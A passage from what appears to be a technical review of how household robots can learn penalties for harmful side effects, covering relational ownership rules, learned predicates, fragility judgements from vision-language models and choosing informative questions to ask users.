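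The post also sketches a version without classes, in which each object is a point in a learned space and the penalty for a change is the distance between that change and the nearest permitted one. These distances depend on how strongly the space encodes each property. If colour is encoded much more strongly than other properties, crushing a blue plastic bottle and smashing a blue vase could count as similar changes, which would bring back the original problem.

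Turner later gave up the idea that impact is mainly about changes in objects. One counterexample was losing one's keys, which can matter a lot even though they are still keys.

### Widening and narrowing the class by example

In the 2017 robot study, users could adjust which objects the robot treated as alike. Devin and colleagues described each proposed region with 256 features from a network pretrained to classify photographs. The robot gave region o an attention weight proportional to exp(w · f(o)), where f(o) is the region's feature vector and w is a vector learned from a few demonstrations. Training adjusted w so that the location of the attended object helped predict how the arm moved.

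The robot learned to pour from a bottle into one brown mug, and then poured into mugs of other colours too. A comparison policy practised on the same mug but learned from raw pixels, with early layers pretrained to find that mug in 2,000 labelled images. It worked on that mug and another brown one but ignored the rest. Devin and colleagues attribute the difference to the first policy's pretrained features, which already grouped mugs together.

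If the user wanted only the brown mug, this generalisation was too broad. With another mug present, the robot chose the right one 50% of the time, and it preferred the pink mug to the brown one. The researchers added six demonstrations of pouring into the brown mug with the pink one nearby. The robot then chose correctly every time, even when the other mug was a black-and-white one that hadn't appeared in the demonstrations.

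In a second task, the robot had to sweep a plastic orange into a dustpan. Its attention at first responded only to oranges, but a few demonstrations with lemons and limes widened the class to include those fruits. The demonstrations taught the robot which objects to act on, not which to protect, but the same approach should work for g, where examples of penalised objects would widen the class and examples of unpenalised ones would narrow it.

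After the extra fruit was added, the sweeping robot correctly ignored an apple, an apricot and a purple cup, but orange and green cups confused it. Devin and colleagues suggest that the round base of a citrus-coloured cup may have looked like an ideal fruit. The lemons and limes had shown the robot that the target didn't have to be orange, but they were also round and brightly coloured, so they couldn't teach it to tell fruit from other objects that looked similar. A demonstration with an orange cup left standing might have done so, but the user would first have had to suspect that cups were a problem.

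## Ownership and other relations

In the hall-table example, "Ana's" was a column in the list of objects, next to "fragile" and "blue". That works as long as Ana is the only owner who matters. In a shared house, Ana and Ben may have identical cups, and no measurement of shape, colour or material shows whose cup the robot is holding. It also matters who is asking, because Ana can tell the robot to throw away her chipped cup but a guest can't. The cup and the action are the same in both cases, so an object-centric penalty is the same for both requests.

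Adding a column for each owner doesn't help much. An office with 20 people would need 20 columns, a label about Ana's things would leave the weight on Ben's column unchanged, and a new colleague would have no column. If the person minds the robot throwing away things that belong to someone else, the penalty has to depend on a relation between the object, its owner and whoever gave the order.

### Predicates, variables and rules

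A *predicate* is a statement with blanks in it, such as ownedBy(x, p), which is true when person p owns object x. The letters x and p are *variables*, which can stand for any object and any person. A *rule* combines predicates into a condition. For a robot that discards things at the request of a person r, the rule might be:

forbid discard(x) if ownedBy(x, p) and p ≠ r

A *relational penalty* charges a cost when such a rule applies. Because the robot is seldom certain who owns what, it's natural to use the expected cost:

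P_relation(s, discard x, r) = 10 × Pr(someone other than r owns x)

Suppose the robot gives a mug a 60% chance of being Ana's and a 50% chance of being Ben's, and treats these as independent because the two might share it. Discarding the mug has a penalty of 5 if Ana asks and 6 if Ben asks. If a guest asks, the chance that someone else owns it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the penalty is 8.

The rule doesn't refer to any particular object. If Ben brings home a kettle unlike anything in the training data, the robot needs no labels about kettles. Given only the fact that Ben owns it, the robot assigns a penalty of 10 to discarding it at anyone else's request.

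Other relations work the same way. The rule "Forbid pull(y) if on(x, y) and fragile(x)" stops a robot from pulling a tablecloth out from under a vase. An object-centric sum misses this harm unless another part of the system has already inferred that pulling the cloth disturbs the vase.

### A robot that learns owners and norms

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that learns both the rules about ownership and who owns what. It keeps a graph that links each object to each person with a probability of ownership. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because an object can have several owners. The system also keeps a database of what people have allowed or forbidden for particular objects. For example, the robot might be free to handle all of Blake's things except one favourite pencil.

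The general rules look like "forbid trash if ownedBy any", where "any" stands for any person the robot knows about. The robot may do whatever no rule or permission forbids. If Alexis is the only person it knows about, and it is 75% sure that a wallet is Alexis's, the rule applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. The robot won't throw the wallet away if 0.75 is above a threshold the user sets. Because the rule has no variable for the requester, it would also stop Alexis from having the wallet thrown away. A designer who wants the "someone else" rule above has to add that variable.

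Suppose the robot reaches for a mug and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan and colleagues point out that the speaker has told the robot who owns the mug, that it mustn't pick the mug up, and why. The system can learn from each of these three pieces of information.

To learn a rule from examples, the system starts with a rule that forbids an action on every object. It then adds conditions so that the rule still covers the newly forbidden object but as few allowed objects as possible. If someone later allows an object that a rule covers, the system looks for an exception that includes this object and as few forbidden ones as possible, and adds that exception to the rule.

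A person can also state a rule directly, and the system adopts it after one instruction (*one-shot learning*). If the rule conflicts with earlier permissions, the system narrows it before adopting it, but never widens it. For example, "Don't touch my stuff!" might mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it hardly ever means "don't touch anyone's stuff".

The system also reasons backwards, from an objection to an owner, with Bayes' rule:

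P(Ana owns x | x is forbidden) = P(x is forbidden | Ana owns x) × P(Ana owns x) / P(x is forbidden)

Suppose the only rule is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", and the robot initially gives an object a 30% chance of being Ana's and, independently, a 20% chance of being Ben's. The chance that the rule forbids discarding it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If someone then stops the robot from discarding the object, the probability that Ana owns it rises to 0.3/0.44, or about 68%, and the probability that Ben owns it rises to about 45%. If another rule forbids discarding red things and the object is red, the objection was certain regardless of who owns it, so the probabilities don't change.

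This inference can go wrong when the vocabulary lacks the relevant predicate. Suppose someone stops the robot from binning a battery because batteries don't belong in household rubbish. If the robot has only the ownership rule, it concludes that the battery has an owner. The system looks for new rules only when more than 10% of the permissions conflict with the current ones, so it would treat an occasional objection of this kind as evidence about owners. Tan and colleagues limit the damage by not using these inferred owners to learn rules or predict other owners.

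When nobody has claimed an object, the system predicts an owner from the object's position, its colour and the last time each person interacted with it. It uses a separate kernel logistic regression classifier for each person, which gives similar objects similar probabilities of belonging to that person.

### Twenty blocks and a Baxter robot

The simulated experiments used 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. Tan and colleagues placed each owner's blocks together and had owners handle their own blocks about 100 times as often as other agents' blocks. They randomly assigned each block one of four colours. The true rules forbade throwing away anything owned, picking up agent 2's blocks, and collecting red blocks.

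The system then had to learn these rules from permissions for some or all of the blocks. Averaged over 100 trials, its rules gave the right answer for these shares of cases:

| Knowledge of owners | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| 40–80% certain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| No learning, everything allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

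The learned rules generally meant the same as the true rules when the owners were certain and at least half the permissions were available. With fewer permissions or uncertain owners, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones. Some of the accuracy in those conditions therefore came from wrong rules that happened to agree with the true rules on these blocks, and such rules could fail on new blocks.

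In a separate test, the system learned the owners of half the blocks and predicted the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy, whether or not it also reasoned from objections. If accuracy was measured over pairs of block and agent, guessing that nobody owns anything would score 75%.

Tan and colleagues also had the system clear the whole workspace and corrected it after each mistake. When the task was to throw away everything except what the rules protected, it made 6.32 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that treats every action as allowed. When the task was to collect the blocks, it made 6.30, compared with 8.75 for the same baseline. It learned the rules for collecting with 97.5% accuracy but the owners with only 34.4%, because the corrections named owners only when ownership mattered to the rule. A robot may therefore learn a task well but learn little about who owns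 the objects it handles.

The physical tests on Baxter, a two-armed robot, were video demonstrations without success rates. In the first, the robot was about to throw away a red object when the user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It went on clearing the table but left the other red objects alone, correctly predicting that they were the user's. In the second, a new user told it to throw away something that belonged to the first user, and it refused. When the new user claimed to be the sole owner, it complied. The penalty is only as reliable as the ownership claims behind it, and this robot accepted a false one. In the third, the robot learned from three forbidden examples and one allowed example not to pick up owned blocks.

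### How colour and position return

The first demonstration could teach the robot a shortcut. If the user owns everything red, the robot can correctly leave the user's red objects alone by treating all red objects as the user's. But if Ben also has a red cup, the robot may treat it as the first user's and let the wrong person decide what happens to it. Even with a perfect rule about owners, the penalty would then depend on colour, because colour would affect the predicted owner. The simulation doesn't test for this, because its colours were random and position did indicate the owner. A useful swap test would put Ben's blocks among Ana's.

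The rule itself can also contain a shortcut. The system's vocabulary includes isColored and inArea because a robot can easily perceive colour and place. If the hall-table labels were about discarding things, "ownedBy Ana", "isColored blue" and "inArea hall table" would still fit them equally well. But relational notation makes the learned rule readable, so a person who sees "forbid trash if isColored blue" can replace it with one instruction.

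The time of last use is a more tempting cue, because people mostly use their own things. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, tested this cue in a simulated home with a family of three, 34 objects and a week of recorded use. They compared two simple heuristics with their own method. In their method, a language model scores each possible owner using the family's roles, the object's history and the objects nearby, and the robot asks about uncertain cases. An answer counted as correct only if it named every owner and no one else.

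| How the robot picks the owner | One user | Sometimes borrowed | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent user | 100% | 60% | 11% |
| Most frequent user | 100% | 73% | 11% |
| Language model with questions | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The recent-user heuristic, a simplified version of Tan and colleagues' predictor, is therefore a shortcut. Its errors on borrowed things are particularly bad for a penalty. If Ben borrows Ana's laptop and the robot treats the last user as the owner, the "someone else" rule allows Ben to have the laptop thrown away.

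Most of the new method's advantage came from asking questions. Without them, it was right for 57% of all objects, compared with 59% for choosing the most recent user and 65% for choosing the most frequent. With questions, it was right for 99%, but it asked an average of 28 questions for 34 objects. The language model's use of context also caused errors. In one run, it assigned Tom's cup to Mary because its guesses about different objects reinforced one another.

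When cups look identical, a robot must also tell which is which. In *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a robot links repeated sightings of the same person or object and records who did what with each object. A language model then judges ownership from this history, treating drinking from a cup as stronger evidence than holding it. On synthetic office records, the model answered every ownership question correctly, but it answered only 33% correctly without the records of interactions. On three hours of sitcom footage, it answered 84% correctly, which fell to 50% when the researchers introduced identity swaps at a rate of 50%. In a real office, the robot went to the correct object among several similar-looking ones in nine of ten attempts. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the ownership of borrowed or briefly handled objects remains uncertain.

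Even a complete history may not settle who owns something. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people and 24 language-model configurations to divide 100 points among the claimants in 42 ownership disputes. For a sword that one person forged from another's iron, people fell into two groups, one giving the smith about 14 points and the other about 70. The models converged on 70. The models agreed on a single view in 28 of the 42 disputes, and people did in 18. A designer who lets a language model label owners would therefore adopt one side of some disputes without noticing that people disagree.

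### Learning relational costs from behaviour

The ownership system learns from explicit permissions, while *relational inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward over predicates from demonstrations. Munzer, Piot and colleagues introduced the first algorithm for it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (2015). They tested it on blocks described by predicates such as on(x, y) and clear(x), which is true when nothing stands on block x.

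The method first trains a classifier to predict the expert's move in each state. It treats the classifier's score for a move, q(s, a), as the total value of making that move. The immediate reward is then the part of this value that the next state s′ doesn't account for:

R(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ max q(s′, b)

where the maximum runs over the next moves b. Finally, the method fits a decision tree to these rewards, with logical statements such as "some block x is on block y" as its tests. An intermediate step adjusts the scores, without changing which moves are best, so that a small tree can represent the reward.

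One of the tasks was to put every block on the floor. When all demonstrations used five blocks, the method often learned one of two rewards. One was high when five blocks were clear, meaning they had nothing on top of them, and the other was high when no block stood on another. These are equivalent with five blocks, but with six, five are also clear when one block is still on top of another, so the first reward is wrong. Munzer and colleagues note that the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either reward, so the choice depends on the learner's hidden assumptions. The first reward is a relational shortcut that doesn't use colour or position.

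Mixing four-block and five-block demonstrations removed the ambiguity. With small trees, rewards learned from the mixture transferred to 15 blocks, which have about 6.6 × 10^13 possible states, compared with 501 for five blocks. In over 98% of test states, all the moves that were best under the learned reward were also best for the expert. The training scenes for a household penalty probably need to vary the number of objects in the same way. If every scene has three things on the hall table, "keep three things on the table" fits the training data as well as "don't break anything".

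In *Generalized Inverse Planning*, Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020) learn *lifted* utilities, which refer to variables and relations instead of particular objects. In one experiment, a demonstrator fetched all the torches from one place, some bamboo from a second and four pieces of clay from a third. The demonstrations had five of each item available, and the learned concepts still worked with six. "All the torches" and "five torches" were the same in training, so this success probably depended on which concepts the search favoured. The method also learned the order of the steps, and after 15 demonstrations of folding clothes it could fold garments with different outlines. The designers supplied the relations in advance, as in the blocks experiments.

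Baert et al. (2023) come closer to a penalty in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*. They infer social norms from behaviour and write them as a logic program, which keeps a learning agent from violating the norms while it explores.

### Learning the predicates themselves

A person can teach a robot predicates for relations that are visible in a scene. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) did this for nine predicates, including "near", "above" and "upright", in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*. The robot's depth camera produces thousands of points per scene, and learning a predicate directly from them would require far too many human labels. A simulator can instead provide each object's position, orientation and size, and a small network learns the predicate from these few numbers and a person's yes-or-no labels. That network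 then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a second network learns the predicate from the camera's points in those scenes.

With 500 labels, or about ten minutes of work for an expert, most of the predicates reached at least 80% accuracy. A network trained directly on the camera data reached about 70% for the three simplest and did no better than chance on the other six. Answering three questions about each predicate also sped up learning for all nine: whether it concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative position matters, and whether size matters. The answers remove inputs that could otherwise become shortcuts.

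A program supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would label the data, although the method tolerated random error rates between 1% and 10%. Accuracy also fell when the robot used a predicate to choose where to put something. Bobu and colleagues report that over 50% of the chosen positions actually satisfied the predicate, well below the 80% accuracy on ordinary test scenes. A penalty that relies on learned predicates may have the same weakness, since planning tends to exploit prediction errors.

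A robot can't learn ownership this way, because ownership isn't visible in the scene. Two photographs of the same cup, taken before and after Ana gives it to Ben, can be identical. The robot has to observe the gift or hear about it to know that the cup is now Ben's.

### Missing predicates and wrong rules

A relational penalty can express only what its vocabulary contains. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a video game in which the player climbs ladders. If the only predicates are for being on a ladder, to its left or to its right, the learner can't tell whether the player is one step or ten steps from the ladder. Similarly, a robot that has ownedBy but no predicate for borrowing can't learn that Ben may use Ana's laptop this week but may not give it away. Tan and colleagues list borrowing among the norms their system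 can't yet represent.

Adding predicates brings back the choice between candidates, and a person can help by saying which predicates matter. In another of Golivand and colleagues' examples, eight predicates describe a diving scene, including the positions of two divers and the direction the player is facing. The expert advises moving up and keeps only the predicate for low oxygen, so the advice applies whenever oxygen is low. The designer can't assume that a capable model will fill in unstated norms without such help. *NormAct* (2026) found that multimodal language models struggled to infer and follow hidden social norms while planning tasks, and that cues generated for the situation improved compliance.

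A wrong rule also transfers as readily as a right one. In the earlier example, the house has 30 fragile things and Ana owns 20 things. If the person meant "don't knock over what is fragile" but the robot learns "don't knock over what Ana owns", at least ten fragile things are left unprotected, whereas one wrong entry in a table of places would misjudge only one cell. But the wrong rule is easier to correct, because the person can fix all of these errors by stating the right rule, provided that the robot has a predicate for fragility and can tell which objects it applies to.

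## Taking properties such as fragility from pretrained models

A robot can't learn from four labels which things are fragile, since nothing on the hall table shows that a light bulb breaks and a wooden salad bowl doesn't. A *pretrained model* may supply this information, because it has already learned from a very large collection of text or images. A large language model works with text, and a vision-language model also accepts images. Either can also provide an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that the network computes for each input.

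| What the model supplies | On the hall table | What this settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | "Protect fragile things" or "protect Ana's things" | Rules that nobody would propose, and probably blueness | Fragility or Ana's ownership |
| A judgement of each object | "Is this lamp fragile?" | Which new objects count as fragile | Whether the penalty should depend on fragility |
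| An embedding | A penalty fitted to the embeddings of the vase, cup, bowl and ball | Which objects count as similar | Which kind of similarity matters |

The first two uses work well together. Suppose a language model gives "fragile" a weight of 0.7 and "Ana's" a weight of 0.3, and a vision-language model gives the clear wine glass a 90% chance of being fragile. If the glass isn't Ana's, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3, compared with 2.5 for the linear model that spread its weight over all four properties. Ana's cushion still gets an undeserved penalty of 3. If the person gave a reason, that would remove the error. Language can also help to mask irrelevant inputs during training.

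### TidyBot and rules written in words

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of rule-writing, applied to tidying rather than side effects. It gave a GPT-3 model a few examples of where a user puts things, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and two dark shirts in the closet. The examples appeared as lines of code, and the model completed a comment summarising them, which said that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored ones in the closet. The model then received only this summary and a list of new objects, and chose a place for each.

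The benchmark has 96 text scenarios, divided equally among living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two unseen objects for each place. In total, Wu and colleagues tested 672 placements of unseen objects.

| How the system placed unseen objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model without the user's examples | 45.6% |
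| With the most similar example in WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings | 67.5% |
| Language model with the examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| With the most similar example in the embedding of CLIP, an image-and-text model | 83.7% |
| Language model with its own summary | 91.2% |
| Language model with a person's summary | 97.5% |

Writing the rule down helped considerably. The CLIP row shows how an embedding can fail. This method usually sorted objects by category even when the user had sorted them by function, so it could put dress pants with sweatpants. The summaries did worst (85.6%) in scenarios that sorted by an attribute such as material, and fragility is also an attribute.

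The most common fault was a summary that just listed the example objects. Older models wrote such lists more often, and one of them scored 84.1% on the example objects but only 75.7% on unseen ones. Such a list is worse in a penalty than in tidying. A tidying robot still has to put an unlisted object somewhere and may choose the right place, but if a penalty covers only listed objects and the wine glass isn't listed, the robot can break it without being penalized.

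The 91.2% figure doesn't measure how often a model would choose fragility over blueness, because Wu and colleagues didn't set out to build scenarios in which two properties always occur together in the examples but separately in the test. In the clothes example, colour was the right answer, so a strong prior against it would have hurt performance.

Later household systems have mostly changed the task. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a successor, APRICOT, that asks the user when preferences are ambiguous. It notes, however, that such systems generally choose a destination for every object without deciding whether the object should be placed. *Set It Up* (2025) adapted TidyBot's summarising step to richer rules about how objects should be arranged relative to one another. *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025)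 ran newer models on TidyBot's data but gave them human-written summaries, so it tested how well the models follow a rule rather than how well they find one.

In *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), a robot records its attempts, a model drafts rules such as "avoid X when Y", and, as an added check, the system tests each rule against new attempts before relying on it. In a simulated brick-insertion task, the robot succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 53% without memory and 23% when it reused raw past experiences. The gain was only 5 points with a weaker model.

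PhysMem requires a rule to have high confidence and at least three supporting cases. "Avoid knocking over blue things" has three supporting cases on the hall table and none against it, so this requirement helps only if new cases distinguish between the candidate properties. A household robot can't test its rules by breaking glasses, so it would have to ask a person about those cases.

### Judging fragility from a picture

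Once "fragile" is the rule, the robot needs a judgement for each object it meets. Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, collected human judgements of household objects from pictures. People saw two objects and chose the more fragile one, meaning the one they would handle more carefully to avoid breaking it. The researchers then fine-tuned a vision-language model on these choices. For each object, they divided the model's probability of answering "yes" to "Is this object fragile?" by its probability of answering "no", which gives a score s. The predicted chance that people call object 1 more fragile than object 2 is

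s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

If the model assigns 80% to "yes" and 20% to "no" for a wine glass, the glass has a score of 80/20 = 4. A plastic cup at 50% each has a score of 1, so the model predicts that people will choose the glass over the cup 80% of the time. These scores rank objects, but the designer still needs labels to set the penalty for each score.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on fragility from 78.4% to 94.6%. When Gao and colleagues asked instead whether the object was "easily breakable", the fine-tuned model scored 83.8%. These figures are rough because there were at most 57 test pairs. The researchers divided the data so that nearly every type of object appeared in both training and testing. The test therefore shows that the model can judge a new mug after seeing other mugs, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar type of object.

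Another approach estimates the material first. *SiPhy* (Le, Kwon et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to propose materials for each part of an object in a single image, then averages the known properties of those materials, weighted by their probabilities. Under a penalty that used this average, a tumbler with a 60% chance of being glass and a 40% chance of being soft plastic would get 6 points out of 10. Compared with an earlier method that needs several views, *SiPhy* reduced the error in density by 35.5% and the error in stiffness by 23.5%.

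Fragility is a different property from density and stiffness, however. Steel is denser and stiffer than glass, but a steel cup survives a fall that would break a glass one. Le and colleagues found that their material predictions correlated only weakly with mass, and improved the results by correcting the estimated thickness. Thickness probably matters at least as much for breakage, since a thin wine glass breaks more easily than a heavy ashtray made of the same glass.

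### Breakable, or similar to glassware?

Measuring fragility directly usually means breaking the object, so the labels come from opinion. Gao and colleagues also assigned some labels by category alone, automatically marking every water glass and television as more fragile than every key, dumbbell, screwdriver and kitchen knife. A model trained on such labels could learn which types of object people consider fragile without learning what makes a particular object break.

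Kabra, Matthey and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging VLM-Based Pipelines to Annotate 3D Objects*, measured how much a model's answers depended on the picture. They asked questions such as "Is this mug fragile?" with an image and "Is a mug fragile?" without one, then computed the distance between the two sets of answer probabilities. Across 44,000 objects, the average distance was 0.11 for fragility and 0.89 for colour, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers, 0.11 corresponds to a shift from 50% "yes" to about 61%. Colour allows many more answers, so it is fairer to compare fragility with another yes-or-no question. The average distance for whether a human can lift the object was 0.13.

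So this model's answers about fragility mostly followed the object's name. That is often reasonable, because most wine glasses break, but it fails on exceptions such as an acrylic wine glass or a glass ornament that resembles metal. The ornament is the more serious case because the robot would treat it as safe to hit.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that pictures can contribute more than this. They asked people mainly about pairs whose category didn't settle the answer. A language model given only the category names scored 64.9% for fragility on these pairs, no better than always giving the most common answer. Both models that saw the pictures did better. But the pictures show only appearance, and nobody tested whether the objects break easily. The fine-tuned model's "fragile" therefore means something like "looks as if people would handle it carefully", which is broader than glassware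 but not the same as breakable.

Knowledge about types can also override what the camera shows. In one case that *QuantiPhy* (2025) examined, a model accurately estimated a car's width, but it used general knowledge about cars rather than the video. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) found that vision-language models struggled particularly with physical and functional properties, and that even the newer reasoning models remained 20% behind people overall.

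### Adding touch

Touch can reveal some properties that can't be seen in pictures. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) recorded people handling objects while wearing a pressure-sensing glove, then asked four models to compare pairs of recordings, for example to judge which of two bottles held more liquid. When the property was visible in the video, the models averaged 66.4% correct. When it was hidden, for instance by an opaque bottle, they averaged 49.8%, about the same as guessing. Adding 34 measurements from the glove as text raised this to 62.9%.

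Zeng and colleagues' model scored 67.4% on the hidden properties when fine-tuned on video alone, and 73.1% with touch added. They suspect that the video-only model had learned visual cues that may be shortcuts, such as using the thickness of a bundle of elastic bands to estimate how many it contained. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests, where a policy without touch solved tasks that were supposed to need it because the ridges on a rough surface were visible on camera. Success on a touch task therefore doesn't prove that the robot used touch.

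A robot may not need a special sensor to tell which of two objects resists squeezing more. In *MIM-VLA* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2026), a robot squeezed two objects in turn and compared the current, position and speed of its gripper motor. Some pairs were a real object and a similar-looking replica. Over 13 pairs, the robot picked the object that resisted more in 75.0% of trials, compared with 48.8% for a baseline without the motor readings.

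*Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's ratings of 35 household objects with measurements from professional instruments. The results are rank correlations, where 1 means the model put the objects in the same order as the instruments did.

| Property | Vision only | Vision and touch |
|---|---|---|
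| Hardness | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Elasticity | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Roughness | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Touch helped with all three, but the ratings remained approximate, and none of them measures fragility. Squeezing would reveal that a rock is made of foam, but a ceramic cup and a steel cup both resist the gripper, so the robot also has to recognise the material. Squeezing a thin glass to find out whether it is fragile may also break it.

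### Decoding fragility from a robot's internal states

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Developers usually build one by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots. A designer might hope that this training has taught the model about fragility, and fit the penalty to the model's internal states. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) tested what information the internal states of seven VLAs contain.

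The main tool was a *linear probe*, a simple model that tries to read a property from the network's internal activity without changing the network. For fragility, the probe takes the vectors xᵢ and xⱼ that the network computes for two objects and predicts that object i is more fragile if

w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b > 0

Xu fitted w and b on 80% of the objects and tested the probe on pairs of the rest. Probes that used the activity for the words naming the object were right about 69% of the time for fragility and for mass, 80% for price and 81% for whether the object typically makes a sound, compared with 50% for guessing. Friction was also harder to decode than these non-physical properties in nearly every part of the network. Accuracy was 41 points above chance for category and 37 for material, but these margins are harder to compare with the others, because guessing among more than two classes succeeds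 less often and leaves more room for improvement.

A second test measured whether objects with similar values of a property have similar vectors. In the activity for camera images, similarity followed price most closely and didn't follow fragility at all. A penalty fitted to an embedding from only a few labels depends mostly on whatever the embedding encodes strongly. On the hall table, price is a fifth candidate property, since the vase, cup and bowl probably all cost more than the rubber ball. Suppose the embedding encodes price twice as strongly as fragility and nothing else separates these objects. The smallest weights that fit then assign 8 of the 10 points to price and 2 to fragility. An expensive leather handbag gets a penalty of 8, and a cheap jam jar gets 2.

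Robot training didn't solve this. The robot models' fragility scores were 10 points lower than the original vision-language models' scores in the activity for the object's name, and 3 points higher in the activity for the image. A designer choosing an embedding for a penalty should therefore compare the original model with the robot version.

A successful probe shows that a simple readout can recover the property, not that the network uses it, and a failed probe doesn't rule out a more complicated encoding. GPT-4.1 produced the labels for Xu's probes by comparing object names, and its fragility comparisons agreed with Gao and colleagues' human labels 81% of the time. Every object with the same name has the same label, so the probes can't show whether a network distinguishes a glass tumbler from an acrylic one.

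Xu therefore also tested behaviour, but only for mass. Six of the models performed 23 simulated tasks with containers at either their usual weight or a much heavier one. The instruction mentioned a full container in 13 tasks, and the image showed coffee or soup in the other ten. For most models, the lifting movements differed no more between the heavier and usual containers than between repeated runs of the same task.

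The exceptions didn't respond to weight either. One model lifted more slowly when the instruction said "full carton of milk", but also when it said "empty carton of milk" or just "carton of milk". Two others lifted faster when they could see the contents, although people lift heavy things more slowly. Xu suggests that the training recordings mainly capture whether a task succeeded rather than how carefully the robot handled the object. If so, a model could encode fragility and still grip a wine glass as hard as a tin can. It seems safer to have one model judge fragility and pass the result to the planner as an explicit penalty, which a person can inspect and correct.

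## Asking about cases that differ in chosen properties

The robot can't learn from a pretrained model whether the person objects because the vase is fragile or because Ana owns it. It can ask, and a few well-chosen questions can replace many labels. A *contrastive query* presents two cases and asks which is worse, for example knocking over Ana's blue vase or a clear vase of hers in the same spot. A *counterfactual query* changes a case the person has already judged, as in "Would you still object if the vase weren't blue?" In both examples, the two cases form a *minimal pair*, meaning they differ in exactly one property.

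The two formats give different information. A contrastive query gives only an order, so if the person picks the blue vase as worse, the clear one could still deserve a penalty of 9 or of 0. The query also needs "equally bad" as a possible answer, because a person to whom colour doesn't matter would otherwise have to choose at random. A counterfactual query shows whether the changed case deserves a penalty, but the person has to imagine that case correctly.

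### Choosing the most informative case

The *information gain* of a question is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it, measured in bits. Four equally likely possibilities amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. If the person always answers correctly, and p is the probability of a "yes", a yes-or-no question gains

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is highest, at 1 bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

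Suppose exactly one of the four hall-table properties matters, and each is equally likely. The robot can always find it with two questions. It first asks about Ana's clear wine glass in the kitchen, which has two of the properties (fragile and Ana's). The chance of an objection is one half, so the answer gives the robot 1 bit of information. If the person objects, the robot asks about a clear glass that isn't Ana's to learn whether fragility or ownership matters. If the person doesn't object, it asks about Ben's blue cushion on the sofa to learn whether being blue or being on the hall table matters.

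A minimal pair is less efficient here. If the robot asks about a clear version of the vase, the objection disappears only if blueness is the property that matters, which has probability 1/4, so the robot gains 0.81 bits on average from the answer. A robot that changes one property at a time finishes after one question with probability 1/4, after two with probability 1/4 and after three with probability 1/2, for an average of 2.25 questions.

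The result is different if the person might require any combination, such as "fragile and blue". There are then 15 possible rules, and the information gains (in bits) change:

| Properties the new object keeps | Exactly one property matters | Any combination may be required |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four (a minimal pair with the vase) | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two of four | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| One of four | 0.81 | 0.35 |

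Four minimal pairs now identify the rule, because each pair shows whether the penalty requires one particular property. No method can guarantee identifying the rule with fewer than four yes-or-no answers, since three answers have only eight possible outcomes, too few to distinguish all the candidate rules.

Assuming that only one property matters saves two questions, but it can produce a wrong rule. If the true rule is "fragile and blue", the person won't object to knocking over either the clear glass or the blue cushion, and the robot will conclude that the hall table is what matters. In *Testing one or multiple* (2019), Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues found that people take this into account when they experiment, changing several variables at once more readily if they believe that few have an effect.

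Minimal pairs can also miss the reasons for an objection. If the person objects to damaging anything that is fragile *or* Ana's, removing just one of the vase's properties never changes their answer, so they still object in all four cases. None of the 15 rules predicts this, which suggests that the person has more than one reason. The robot can then start from the rubber ball and add one property at a time to find which properties are sufficient by themselves.

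### Asking only about things that affect the plan

Questions take up the person's time, so the robot should skip those that couldn't change what it does. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) developed a way to do this for side effects in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. Their robot sorts the things around it into free (it may change them), locked (it must not) and unknown, and treats anything unknown as locked until the person gives permission.

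In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Two others each require moving a box and opening a door, and a fourth goes around the boxes but needs the same door. The algorithm first plans as if the robot may change everything it is unsure about, and notes what the plan changes. It then forbids changing different combinations of those things and replans, until no plan changes anything new. This leaves the carpet, two boxes and a door to ask about. The robot doesn't ask about the room's third box or other doors because no plan would disturb them.

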